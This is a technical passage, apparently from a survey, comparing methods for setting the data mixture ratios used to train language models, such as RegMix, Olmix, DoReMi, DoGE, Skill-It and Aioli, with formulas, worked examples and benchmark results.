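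Liu and colleagues used 17 domains from the Pile, an open collection of text. They drew the 512 mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that sum to one, centred on the natural distribution. They tested the trees on 256 new mixtures at the same scale. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98, where 1 means the order is exactly right. A linear model reached 0.90. For the same compute, training more proxy models worked better than training each one for longer. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each.

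Liu and colleagues used the loss on web pages as the target. They had expected the loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide to benchmark scores, but in 64 larger models the loss on web pages followed the scores more closely. For the final mixture, they averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss, because the prediction for a single mixture may be too optimistic.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture had an average benchmark score of 47.3, compared with 45.1 for the weights that the Pile's creators chose by hand. Training on web pages alone gave 46.8, which is most of the same improvement without a swarm of small training runs.

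Liu and colleagues also argue that simple mixing laws miss how domains interact. They plotted the loss on each domain against its own weight on logarithmic scales and found a nearly straight line for a set of mathematics problems, but not for most other domains. This counts against a law that uses only a domain's own weight, but it doesn't refute the full formula from Ye and colleagues, which uses all the weights.

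### Clusters and repeated search

Both methods need someone to define the domains first. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method from NVIDIA, creates them automatically. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar meanings. An algorithm then sorts the documents into 1,000 clusters. Classifiers remove the low-quality clusters, and the method merges similar ones until about 20 remain. However, documents with similar meanings don't necessarily have similar effects on training.

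CLIMB also spreads its proxy runs over several rounds. Diao and colleagues argue that a single random swarm wastes many runs on poor mixtures. Their search works as follows:

1. Train proxy models on 64 random mixtures and fit boosted trees to the results.
2. Use the trees to rank untested mixtures, and train proxy models on 32 drawn at random from the top of the ranking.
3. Fit the trees again to all the results, and repeat with 16 more mixtures.
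4. Choose the mixture with the best prediction.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained further on 40 billion tokens of the resulting mixture averaged 60.4 on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for RegMix's mixture and 57.9 for randomly selected data. The schedule made little difference, as two rounds and four rounds both gave about 60.1 with the same total number of runs. Doubling the number of runs raised the score to 61.1.

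These results apply to a late stage of training, because the model had already seen 10 trillion tokens. The search gave most of the weight to a few clusters. Diao and colleagues got more even weights when they searched for a mixture to train a model from scratch. They suggest that a new model needs broader data, while a model with a good foundation can concentrate on a few domains.

### Adding model size and run length to the formula

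Ye and colleagues need separate curves to get from small models to large ones. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that this adds to the number of runs. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, a study led from Apple, put everything into one formula. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the loss on a chosen kind of text is

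L(N, D, p) = E + 1 / (C₁p₁^γ₁ + … + Cₘpₘ^γₘ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

All the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to small runs. The second term depends on the mixture, and the last two shrink as the model and the run get larger. Because the terms are added, the best mixture is the same at every scale. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that adding the terms amounts to assuming that the ranking of mixtures doesn't change with scale.

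A second version, the joint law, allows the best mixture to depend on scale. It replaces the constants A and B with functions of the weights:

A(p) = (a₁p₁ + … + aₘpₘ)^γ_A

B(p) = (b₁p₁ + … + bₘpₘ)^γ_B

For m domains, the joint law has 5 + 4m constants to fit, compared with 5 + 2m for the additive law. With seven domains, that is 33 instead of 19.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on mixtures not used for fitting. The average error was 1.4% for the additive law and 1.3% for the joint law. The additive law's error was 0.3% for C4 but 4.5% for Wikipedia.

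Even an error of 1% can matter when the curve is flat. In the example with web pages and code, 1% of the average is about 0.011, more than twice the difference between using 50% and 63% code. The error can change which mixture is chosen if it is larger for some mixtures than for others, but not if it shifts every prediction by the same amount.

The compute saved depends on how many small runs a developer needs. Shukor and colleagues found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for an accurate fit with up to eight domains. However, in their main experiment they tested up to 60 mixtures at each of four model sizes. Together, these runs took about four times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter run whose loss they were used to predict. The method would save compute with fewer small runs or a much longer final run.

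Their results also depended on which loss they chose to minimize. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss across the training domains scored 32 on MMLU. Another model of the same size, trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality data used for alignment, scored 37. The uniform mixture scored 30, and the natural distribution scored 25, about what guessing would achieve. The formula assumes that every domain has an unlimited supply of new text and that the mixture stays fixed for the whole run.

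### OlmixBase

Researchers who propose a mixing law usually report that theirs works best. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, reports that in four test settings, the mixtures chosen by its law gave better results than those from the exponential formula, RegMix and the additive law.

In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of law on the same 24 web topics and found that which one fitted best depended on the number of proxy runs, which likely explains the disagreement. With 25 runs, a power law from the BiMix method fitted best. With 75 or more, the log-linear law did. Boosted trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well. With 128 runs, the log-linear law also led to the best 1-billion-parameter model.

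OlmixBase is the method that Chen and colleagues built from these comparisons and used for Olmo 3. The table sets it beside the others.

| Method | Proxy model size (parameters) | Number of mixtures tested | Mixing law | How it chooses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Mixing Laws | 70 to 410 million | 20, for 7 domains | Log-linear | Lowest predicted loss |
| RegMix | 1 million | 512, for 17 domains | Boosted trees | Average of the 100 best predictions |
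| CLIMB | 350 million | 112, for 21 clusters | Boosted trees, refitted each round | Best prediction after three rounds |
| Apple's scaling laws | 412 million to 1.4 billion | Up to 60 per model size, for 7 domains | Formula with model size, tokens and weights | Lowest predicted loss |
| OlmixBase | 30 million | At least 3(m + 1), for m domains | Log-linear, one per task | Lowest predicted error plus a penalty |

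A log-linear law for m domains has m + 1 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 runs. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times that minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. With three times the minimum, the proposed mixture was already almost as good as the best one they found at all four domain counts. This means 75 runs for 24 domains. For RegMix's 17 domains, it would mean 54 runs instead of 512, although RegMix would have to replace its decision trees with the log-linear law.

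OlmixBase fits a separate law to each task and then averages the predictions:

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + … + aᵢₘpₘ)

The alternative is to fit one law to the average error, but that would fail in the example with web pages and code. The true average falls and then rises as x increases, which takes two exponentials to describe. A single exponential can only rise or only fall, so its lowest point would always be at 0% or 100% code. In Chen and colleagues' test, separate laws led to a 1-billion-parameter model with an average BPB of 0.765, and a single law led to 0.774.

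To choose the mixture, OlmixBase minimises

average of fᵢ(p) + λ × [p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₘ ln(pₘ/qₘ)]

where q is the natural distribution and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The part in square brackets, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from it. OlmixBase also limits how often each domain can repeat.

### Why the exact optimum did worse

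The average of several log-linear laws is convex, so a solver can find its exact minimum without getting stuck in a local one. Chen and colleagues compared this exact solution with versions that included the penalty and with the best of many random mixtures. The exact solution necessarily had the lowest predicted error, but when they trained 1-billion-parameter models on the mixtures, the mixture found with a penalty of λ = 0.05 performed best. They attribute this to errors in the fitted laws and differences between the proxy models and the larger model.

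In the web and code example, suppose code makes up 10% of the available data. With λ = 0.05, the best share of code falls from 63% to 45%, but the predicted average error rises only from 1.085 to 1.094.

Now suppose the law for question answering is a little wrong, and the true coefficient of x is 1.1 instead of 0.9. The real average error is then 1.120 at 63% code and 1.115 at 45%, so the penalised mixture is better, even though the fitted law predicted it would be worse.

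A mistake in the other direction would favour the exact solution, but the two kinds of mistake are not equally likely at the chosen mixture. A solver minimises the prediction, so it tends to pick mixtures for which the law predicts too low a value. The proxy mixtures are also centred on the natural distribution, so they provide less evidence about mixtures far from it. The penalty reduces both problems.

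### When the datasets change

A mixing law covers a fixed list of domains, which is a problem when teams keep changing their datasets. The law has no coefficient for a dataset added after it was fitted, and its coefficient for a rewritten dataset may be wrong. Repeating the small training runs after every change would use up much of the compute the method saves.

Chen and colleagues' answer is mixture reuse. It keeps the ratios between the unchanged domains and treats all of them together as one domain:

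1. Freeze the ratios between the domains that haven't changed.
2. Combine those domains into a single bundle.
3. Run OlmixBase on the bundle and the new or changed domains.
4. Divide the bundle's weight according to the frozen ratios.

Suppose the current mixture is 55% web pages and 45% code, and the developer adds academic papers. OlmixBase then weighs only two domains, the existing mixture, whose proportions stay fixed, and the papers. If it gives them 80% and 20%, the final mixture is 44% web pages, 36% code and 20% papers. This saves few proxy runs here, but the saving grows with the number of domains. Adding one dataset to 24 web topics would take 9 proxy runs, whereas a full recalculation would take 78.

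Freezing the ratios can make the mixture worse. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, assuming that the log-linear law is exactly right and that the solver finds the true optimum:

extra error ≤ C × κ × (distance between the frozen ratios and the new best ratios)

C is a constant, and the coupling term, κ, is large when the frozen domains and the recalculated ones affect the same tasks. For example, a new code dataset affects many of the same tasks as web pages about software development, so the best share for those pages may change. Developers can then take the software pages out of the bundle and recalculate their weight too, which Chen and colleagues call partial reuse.

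They tested mixture reuse and partial reuse on a sequence of changes modelled on the development of Olmo. The sequence began with 24 web topics. They added 15 programming languages and then six other sources, revised a collection of academic PDFs, removed a set of mathematical code, and split the PDFs into 21 topics, which left 64 domains. Recalculating the whole mixture after each change took 832 proxy runs in total. Mixture reuse achieved about 95% of the improvement from full recalculation with 216 runs, and partial reuse achieved about 98% with 272.

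Reusing the old proxy runs involved 268 runs and worked slightly less well than reusing the old ratios. Runs that included a dataset that has since been removed or rewritten no longer correspond to any mixture of the current data.

*Chameleon* (2025) trains one proxy model instead of a swarm and calculates the weights from that model's embeddings of the domains, so it can include a new domain without further proxy training. It reports better overall results than Data Mixing Laws with about a hundredth of the compute. However, the paper acknowledges that the comparison used weights Ye and colleagues had tuned for a different validation set.

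### CausalMix

Mixture reuse still needs new proxy runs after each change. *CausalMix* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is meant to avoid these runs by making the law depend on measurable features of the data. If the law captures how difficulty or quality changes the value of each domain, developers can measure these features in a new dataset and calculate the mixture without new proxy runs.

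The method is for SFT. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters 512 times, using data from Tulu 3 in five domains: code, mathematics, following instructions, knowledge and safety. For each run, they took these steps:

1. Draw a random pool of examples.
2. Measure three features of the pool: how hard its text is to predict, how well written it is, and how complex its reasoning is.
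3. Choose a random mixture of the five domains and train on 100,000 examples from the pool.
4. Record the average benchmark score.

They then fitted a law of this form, where x stands for the pool's features:

score ≈ g(x) + θ₁(x) ln p₁ + … + θₘ(x) ln pₘ

The baseline g(x) is the part of the score that depends only on the pool. Each θ measures how much the score rises as one domain's share grows, and can differ between pools. The logarithm makes the returns diminish, since raising a domain's share from 5% to 10% has the same effect as raising it from 20% to 40%.

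To estimate θ, Tang and colleagues use double machine learning, a technique from economics. They predict each run's score from the pool's features and subtract the prediction, then do the same for the logarithms of the weights. They fit θ to what remains. They do this to avoid crediting a mixture for a good score that came from a good pool.

They describe this as removing confounding, but their experiment had little to remove because they chose the mixtures at random, without looking at the pools. The technique can still help by removing score differences that come from the pools.

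The best weights follow directly from the law. If every θ is positive, the sum is highest when each weight is proportional to its θ, so θ values of 3 and 1 give weights of 75% and 25%. Domains with a negative θ get no weight. A second version scores 100,000 random mixtures and averages the best 100, as RegMix does.

Tang and colleagues tested the predicted mixtures on a 7-billion-parameter model with 800,000 examples. The search version averaged 62.3 on the benchmarks used to develop the method, compared with 60.0 for equal weights. The whole gain came from code, which rose from 53.6 to 64.4, and safety, which rose from 53.5 to 61.0. Scores for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions all fell slightly. On benchmarks not used in the fitting, equal weights scored higher, with 49.6 against 48.0.

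The evidence that the pool's features help is also mixed. Removing them lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 61.3. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the version without features scored 33.3, while the two versions of CausalMix scored 32.8 and 33.9.

The most relevant test for changing datasets used a collection of long worked answers that was not used in the original 512 runs. Tang and colleagues refitted the law to the code and mathematics scores from those runs, measured the new data, and calculated a mixture without training new proxy models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model from a newer series on 20,000 examples. The model averaged 66.7 on code and mathematics, compared with 63.8 for equal weights and 61.4 for RegMix. The collection contained only code and mathematics, so the method had to set only one ratio.

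## The case for adjusting ratios while a model trains

Supporters of adjusting the ratios during training argue that no single mixture suits the whole run, because the most useful data changes as the model learns. In their survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of code and mathematics, which speed up learning when the data budget is small. As the budget grows, adding more of either helps less, and more varied web text may become more important.

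Adjusting ratios during training can also save compute. The model's loss on each domain already shows where it is still weak, and its gradients show which domains would help with which others. A method that uses this information needs only a few preliminary runs, or none, instead of a large swarm.

DoReMi and DoGE adjust the mixture weights while a small proxy model trains, then train the full-size model on the average of those weights. Skill-It and Aioli adjust the weights during the final run. Good results from DoReMi or DoGE therefore don't show that changing the mixture partway through the final run helps.

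### The shared update

All four methods change the weights with essentially the same formula. They calculate a signal sⱼ for each domain j, which is higher when the domain should get more weight, and then set

new pⱼ = pⱼ × exp(η × sⱼ) / Z

The step size η controls how fast the weights change, and Z makes them sum to one. If all the signals are equal, the weights stay the same.

In DoReMi, the signal is the excess loss, which measures how far the proxy model trails a reference model on a domain. Suppose three domains each have a weight of one third, their excess losses are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the step size is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.49, 1.11 and 1, which add up to 3.60. Dividing each by this total gives new weights of about 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28.

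The changes compound, so with the same excess losses, a second step would give weights of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22, and after ten steps the first domain would have 94% of the weight. Normally the proxy model improves on a domain that gets more weight, so its excess loss falls and its weight stops growing. DoReMi also replaces 0.1% of the mixture with a uniform one at every step, which keeps all the weights above zero.

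### DoReMi

High loss on one kind of text doesn't necessarily mean that a model would benefit from more of it. Some text, such as a list of random numbers, stays unpredictable however long the model trains. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) therefore subtracts the loss of a trained reference model from the loss of the proxy model, which is still training. A large difference shows that a model of the reference model's size can learn the text but the proxy model hasn't yet.

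The method has five steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the natural distribution.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size on batches drawn equally from all domains.
3. At each step, calculate the excess loss on every token, count negative values as zero, and average the results within each domain.
4. Update the weights, and multiply each domain's loss by its weight before adjusting the proxy model.
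5. Average the weights over all steps and train the full-size model on that mixture.

The proxy model and the weights pull in opposite directions. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following sum smaller, while the update moves the weights to make it larger:

p₁(L₁(θ) − L₁(reference)) + … + pₘ(Lₘ(θ) − Lₘ(reference))

The largest possible value puts all the weight on the domain with the highest excess loss, so the method is designed to improve the worst case.

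Xie and colleagues trained two models with 280 million parameters to set the domain weights for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile's 22 domains. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute needed for the large one. The large model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained with the Pile's default weights, and it reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

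The weights raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from the default 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Even so, the large model predicted every domain better, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and that very unpredictable text also needs few because a model's initial guesses already fit it fairly well. Training on text between these extremes may also help the model predict other domains.

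The weights also depended on the size of the proxy model. A proxy with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million weighted OpenWebText2, a different collection of web pages, more heavily than Pile-CC. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with these weights still beat the default but was worse than the one trained with the smaller proxy's weights.

### DoGE

DoReMi reduces the gap between a model and its reference, but developers usually want low average loss. *DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) uses no reference model and estimates how much training on each domain would reduce the average loss at the next step.

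They do this with gradients. Write gⱼ for the gradient of the loss on domain j. A small training step on domain j lowers the loss on domain i by roughly the step's size times gᵢ · gⱼ, the inner product, which multiplies the matching components of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when the same change to the model helps both domains and negative when helping one harms the other. The signal adds up the effects on all domains:

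sⱼ = gⱼ · (g₁ + … + gₘ)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for web pages, (1, 2) for code and (−1, 1) for poetry. They sum to (2, 4), so the signals are 8, 10 and 2. Web pages and code each get 5 of their signal from their own gradient. Code scores higher because training on it would also improve the model on poetry, while training on web pages would make the model slightly worse at poetry.

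The same method can target text that isn't in the training data by replacing the sum with the target's gradient. When the target was Catalan and the training data were Wikipedia articles in five other languages, DoGE gave more weight to French and Spanish. For Dutch, it gave more weight to German.

For the main experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a proxy model with 82 million parameters for 10,000 steps. They then used the average domain weights from that run to train a model with 684 million parameters on SlimPajama, a dataset with seven domains. Average perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better) was 15.8 with DoGE, 16.5 with a uniform mixture and 17.2 with DoReMi. Training DoReMi's small models for five times as many steps lowered its average perplexity to 16.1.

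DoGE's weights changed as the proxy model learned. It gave more weight to arXiv and Stack Exchange early on, then gradually shifted towards web pages and Wikipedia. To test whether a larger model would benefit from this order, Fan and colleagues divided the proxy run into 2, 3 or 10 stages and trained the larger model on each stage's average weights in turn. The total amount of data from each domain was the same as with the fixed average, so only the order differed.

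None of the schedules clearly improved average perplexity. Two or three stages helped with harder domains such as Wikipedia and web pages, but ten stages gave a much worse model than the fixed mixture. This counts against the idea that adapting the mixture to a model's changing needs always helps. However, the schedules came from a smaller model and were not adjusted to the larger model's progress.

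### Skill-It

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, measure in advance which kinds of data, which they call skills, help a model learn others. One skill is a prerequisite for another if training on an equal mix of both teaches the second with no more total data than training on the second alone.

For example, they trained a model to write questions in Spanish using equal amounts of Spanish question writing, English question writing, Spanish question answering and English question answering. Its loss on Spanish question writing was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task, even though it saw only a quarter as many examples of the task.

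Skill-It records these effects in a graph. Measuring them thoroughly requires training on every skill and every pair of skills, which would take 276 short runs for 23 skills. An approximation needs only 23 runs, each of which trains on one skill and records how the loss on all the others changes. Developers can make the measurements on a smaller model.

During the final run, Skill-It combines the graph with the current losses. If Aᵢⱼ is how much training on skill j helps with skill i, and Lᵢ is the current loss on skill i, the signal is

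sⱼ = A₁ⱼL₁ + … + AₘⱼLₘ

Skill-It gives a skill more weight if it helps with other skills that still have high loss. Once the model has learned those skills, the weight moves elsewhere. Skill-It adds up the signals from the last few rounds of training, so a single measurement has less influence.

The clearest evidence for changing weights comes from an artificial logic puzzle in which each answer depends on a chain of earlier ones. Skill-It gave more weight to the prerequisites first and to the slower skills later. A model trained this way reached 99.4% accuracy and learned faster than one trained with equal weights for all the skills. On 23 categories of written instructions, Skill-It's validation loss was 3.2% lower than that of random sampling.

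In the largest experiment, Chen and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, using Skill-It weights that they calculated once from the graph and kept fixed. This mixture gave higher benchmark accuracy after 1 billion tokens than a uniform mixture did after 3 billion. The result supports measuring how domains affect one another, but the experiment didn't test whether adjusting the weights during training helps.

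The graph is also useful only for some ways of dividing the data. Sorting a set of instructions by type produced a graph with 97% of the possible links, meaning that nearly every type helped with every other. Sorting legal texts by source produced only 4%. Skill-It weights all skills equally when every link is present, and gives more weight to those with the highest loss when there are no links.

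### One framework for all of them

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, show that these methods and Data Mixing Laws solve the same problem with different estimates. They divide training into rounds and assume that the loss on domain i after the next round is

next Lᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ × σ(−(Aᵢ₁p₁ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ))

Here Aᵢⱼ describes how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. The function σ is either the identity, which makes the law linear, or the exponential, which makes it log-linear. Data Mixing Laws treats the whole run as one round and uses the log-linear version. The other methods use the linear version in every round, with the current loss as cᵢ.

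The shared update follows from the linear law. To reduce the total loss after the next round, a method should move weight towards domains that lower the losses most in total. If the scale bᵢ is included in A, the signal is

sⱼ = A₁ⱼ + … + Aₘⱼ

What separates the methods is how they estimate A.

| Method | Source of A | Preliminary runs for m domains | Run in which the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
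| Data Mixing Laws | A fit to finished runs | At least m + 1 | None |
| DoReMi | Excess loss over a reference model | 2 | Proxy run |
| DoGE | Inner products of gradients | 1 | Proxy run |
| Skill-It | Skills graph and current losses | At least m | Final run |
| Aioli | Loss changes earlier in the same run | 0 | Final run |

DoReMi sets Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i and j are different domains, which amounts to assuming that training on code helps only with code. Skill-It allows for effects between domains, but its graph stays fixed as the model trains.

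Chen and colleagues tested the assumptions on models with 160 million parameters. When they fitted the laws directly to training results, the log-linear law explained 99% of the variation in loss and the linear law 95%. The laws were therefore accurate in these tests, but existing methods often used the wrong values of A. The researchers found the right values by pausing training at a chosen point, trying a range of mixtures for the next round, and fitting A to the results. Methods with better estimates of A tended to do better relative to a uniform mixture, although the accuracy of the estimates explained only about half of the variation in performance.

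### Aioli

Aioli estimates A from the run it is adjusting. It begins with equal weights and repeats four steps in every round:

1. Use part of the round for short tests, each on a mixture that comes almost entirely from one domain. Run them several times in random order.
2. After each test, measure how much the loss on every domain has fallen.
3. Average the results, solve for A, and update the weights.
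4. Train on the new mixture for the rest of the round.

Suppose a short test on web pages lowers the web loss by 0.03 and the code loss by 0.01, while a short test on code lowers them by 0.01 and 0.05, respectively. Ignoring the small share of other data in each test, the signal for each source is the sum of its reductions, 0.04 for web pages and 0.06 for code, so code gains weight. Losses fall more slowly late in training, so Aioli rescales A in each round to stop the early updates from dominating.

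The tests are part of normal training, so Aioli needs no preliminary runs, but it must measure the loss on held-out text many times. To reduce this work, Chen and colleagues suggest using less held-out text or keeping each estimate of A for longer.

They also used Aioli to correct ratios from other methods. Each method could use at most half the length of the final run to find its weights, which makes mistakes more likely. They compared keeping those weights for the whole run with switching to Aioli partway through. Switching lowered average perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 on average and 12.0 at most. However, Aioli resets the weights to equal when it takes over, so part of the gain may come from dropping a bad mixture rather than from continued adjustment.

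### Oscillating weights

A model usually sees each piece of pretraining text only once, so every update relies on a new, noisy sample. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that this makes DoReMi's weights swing back and forth. Averaging the weights helps only if the run is long enough. When Fan and colleagues lengthened DoReMi's small runs from 10,000 steps to 50,000, the final weights of the seven domains changed by 0.08 on average, compared with an average weight of 0.14.

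The Bayesian method, published in July, learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights. At each step of a proxy run, it does the following:

1. Measure the current loss on a small batch from each domain.
2. Feed the losses into a small neural network, which returns two numbers, aⱼ and bⱼ, for each domain.
3. Use them to draw a random positive number for each domain from a Gamma distribution with average aⱼ/bⱼ.
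4. Draw a mixture from the Dirichlet distribution that these numbers define, and train the proxy model on it.
5. Adjust the network to favour mixtures that lower the loss on a validation set.

For the last step, Yuan and colleagues move the proxy model's parameters slightly towards better validation performance, then slightly away from it, and compare the training losses. The comparison approximates the inner product of a domain's gradient and the target's gradient, which is the signal DoGE uses when it has a separate target. A penalty also discourages the distribution from concentrating on a few mixtures without enough evidence.

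The final weights are proportional to aⱼ/bⱼ, so ratios of 6, 3 and 1 would give 60%, 30% and 10%. The method makes the search for these weights more stable, but they stay fixed while the full-size model trains.

Yuan and colleagues report much smoother weights than DoReMi's. They also report matching RegMix's average accuracy on general benchmarks with 0.8% of its training compute. The accuracy matters more than the smoothness, since weights can settle quickly on a poor mixture. The saving may be modest in absolute terms, because RegMix's small runs used only about 2% of the compute needed to train the final model.

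### Choosing a new mixture when the data change

In *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (May 2026), Hu, Gandhi and colleagues apply the same idea to every stage of training. They point out that anyone who starts from a published model rarely has a matching small model to experiment on. Their method, OP-Mix, uses the current model for these experiments instead.

It uses low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that training can change while the model's own parameters stay fixed. When new datasets arrive, OP-Mix takes these steps:

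1. Train one adapter on the existing mixture and one on each new dataset.
2. Combine the adapters in many different proportions and measure the loss of each combination. An adapter made from 70% of the old one and 30% of a new one stands in for training on a 70:30 mixture.
3. Fit a log-linear mixing law to the results and use it to choose a mixture, with a penalty like OlmixBase's.
4. Train the whole model on that mixture.

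The old domains keep their relative proportions, as in Olmix's mixture reuse. Hu and colleagues use the combined adapters only to predict results. When they permanently added the adapters to the model instead of training it on the chosen mixture, the model did significantly worse.

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 150 to 530 million parameters on five domains. OP-Mix followed the natural distribution for the first 20% of the tokens and then chose a mixture for the rest, so the weights changed only once. Average perplexity was 6.3% better than with the natural distribution throughout and 5% to 6% better than with Olmix. They attribute the improvement over Olmix to testing mixtures on the model itself.

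The case is stronger when the data change. When models of the same sizes received five new datasets one after another, training on each in turn made them forget much of what they had learned before. OP-Mix nearly matched retraining on all the data together, with up to 66% less compute. In a similar test with three sets of instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with OP-Mix reached 60.0% average accuracy. A more elaborate method, in which the model also learns from its own answers, reached 60.2% but used about 20 times as much compute. Combining the two methods gave 61.9%.

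### Engineering objections

A method that works in a small experiment may be hard to use in a large training system. In *DomainPilot*, Zhang (2026) points out that large systems read data from storage in long, continuous stretches and load the next batch before the processors need it. Changing the mixture from batch to batch forces the system to jump between files and can make the preloaded data useless, leaving expensive processors idle. Zhang adds that Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, reads from fixed binary files in a way that makes it impractical to rebuild the data loader during a run.

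This is a strong objection to methods that change the mixture in every batch. It doesn't apply to a full-size model trained on weights from DoReMi, DoGE or the Bayesian method, because those weights stay fixed. OP-Mix changes its mixture only occasionally, and Skill-It does so once per round. The objection applies more to Aioli, because its short tests switch mixtures many times within a round.

Another option is to leave the data unchanged and multiply each domain's loss by a weight that changes during training. Zhang considers this the only practical option for very large runs, but it can produce worse models. Xie and colleagues trained their proxy models this way, and the 1-billion-parameter one did worse on all 22 domains than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the default mixture. Fan and colleagues also found that their proxy model did worse than a model of the same size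 trained with the proxy's average domain weights.

Zhang's objection to the amount of compute DoReMi needs is weaker. The DomainPilot paper says DoReMi takes three times the compute of normal training, which would be true if the reference, proxy and final models were all the same size. In the main DoReMi experiment, the reference and proxy models were small and added 8%. The DomainPilot paper also says no one has tested DoReMi on more than 30 billion tokens, but the batch size and number of steps that Xie and colleagues report come to about 105 billion.

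The remaining objection is that a high loss on one example is ambiguous. The text may be corrupted, difficult, new to the model, or so short that the measurement is unreliable. A method that gives more weight to high-loss examples may therefore train more heavily on corrupted text. Zhang raises this objection against methods that weight individual examples, and addresses it by averaging the loss over thousands of tokens in each domain.

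Averaging the loss over a domain removes the effect of a few odd examples, but the average can be high either because the domain is difficult or because it is full of errors. To separate these cases, DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss, which should also be high on text that no model can learn. DoGE and Aioli instead estimate how much training on a domain would reduce the loss.

DomainPilot uses the losses from one run to choose a mixture for another, and doesn't change the mixture during a run. It records the loss on each domain and fits a curve to show how quickly each is improving. In SFT of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the new mixture scored 1.8 to 3.8 points higher than the hand-tuned one on four benchmarks. But the curves explained only 18% to 64% of the variation in loss for the five domains with published fits. They also treat each domain separately, and Zhang has not yet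 tested the planned second stage, which would measure how domains affect one another.

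## Whether learned ratios beat simple ones and hold for larger models

Learning mixture weights takes extra compute and effort, so it is only worthwhile if the results beat those of rules that need no test runs. Two papers with Mayee Chen as a lead author seem to disagree about whether they do. *Aioli*, which Chen co-led with Michael Hu, found that no earlier method consistently beat a uniform mixture. *Olmix* found that learned weights beat the natural distribution by about 12%.

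### Five methods against a uniform mixture

For *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of the seven domains in SlimPajama. They compared a uniform mixture with four published methods, a grid search that tries ten mixtures and keeps the best, and Aioli, their method for adjusting the mixture during training. They scored each model by its average perplexity on held-out text from the domains it was trained on.

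Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 26 means the model's average loss was the same as if it had given equal probability to each of 26 possible tokens.

The table shows each method's perplexity minus that of the uniform mixture, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Training domains | Grid search | Data Mixing Laws | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
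| arXiv, Stack Exchange | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | −0.41 | −0.11 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| All seven | +0.49 | +1.64 | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |

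Every method except Aioli did worse than the uniform mixture at least once. DoReMi fell furthest behind, by 6.9 points, when it gave GitHub 71% of the weight in a mixture with Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Aioli beat the uniform mixture in all six cases, by an average of 0.27 points.

However, beating a baseline every time is a strict standard. Together, grid search and the four published methods beat the baseline in 17 of 30 comparisons. Skill-It won five of its six, and its average gain of 0.24 was close to Aioli's. Aioli had the best score in only two combinations, one of them by 0.001.

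Aioli may be reliable partly because it stays close to the uniform mixture. In one run on all seven domains, its average weights were between 14.0% and 14.4%, while equal weights would be 14.3%. The weights did move during training, but perplexity improved by less than 1%. The gain also depended on the settings, and Chen and colleagues chose different settings for each combination of domains. When they varied the share of each round spent on short tests, the gain on arXiv and Stack Exchange ranged from 0.003 to 0.28.

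The runs were also very short. Multiplying batch size by number of steps gives about 82 million tokens for the smaller combinations and 655 million for all seven domains, or roughly 0.5 and 4 tokens per parameter. The *Olmix* models trained on 100 tokens per parameter. A mixture that works well early in training may not work well later.

Having too few test runs explains some of the poor results. Data Mixing Laws had ten runs to fit its formula. The *Olmix* team later recommended three times the minimum number of runs, which is 9 for two domains, 12 for three and 24 for seven. Data Mixing Laws beat the uniform mixture on all three pairs of domains and on one of the two sets of three, but not on the full set of seven. Chen and colleagues suspected that more runs would have helped.

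### A thousand times more data

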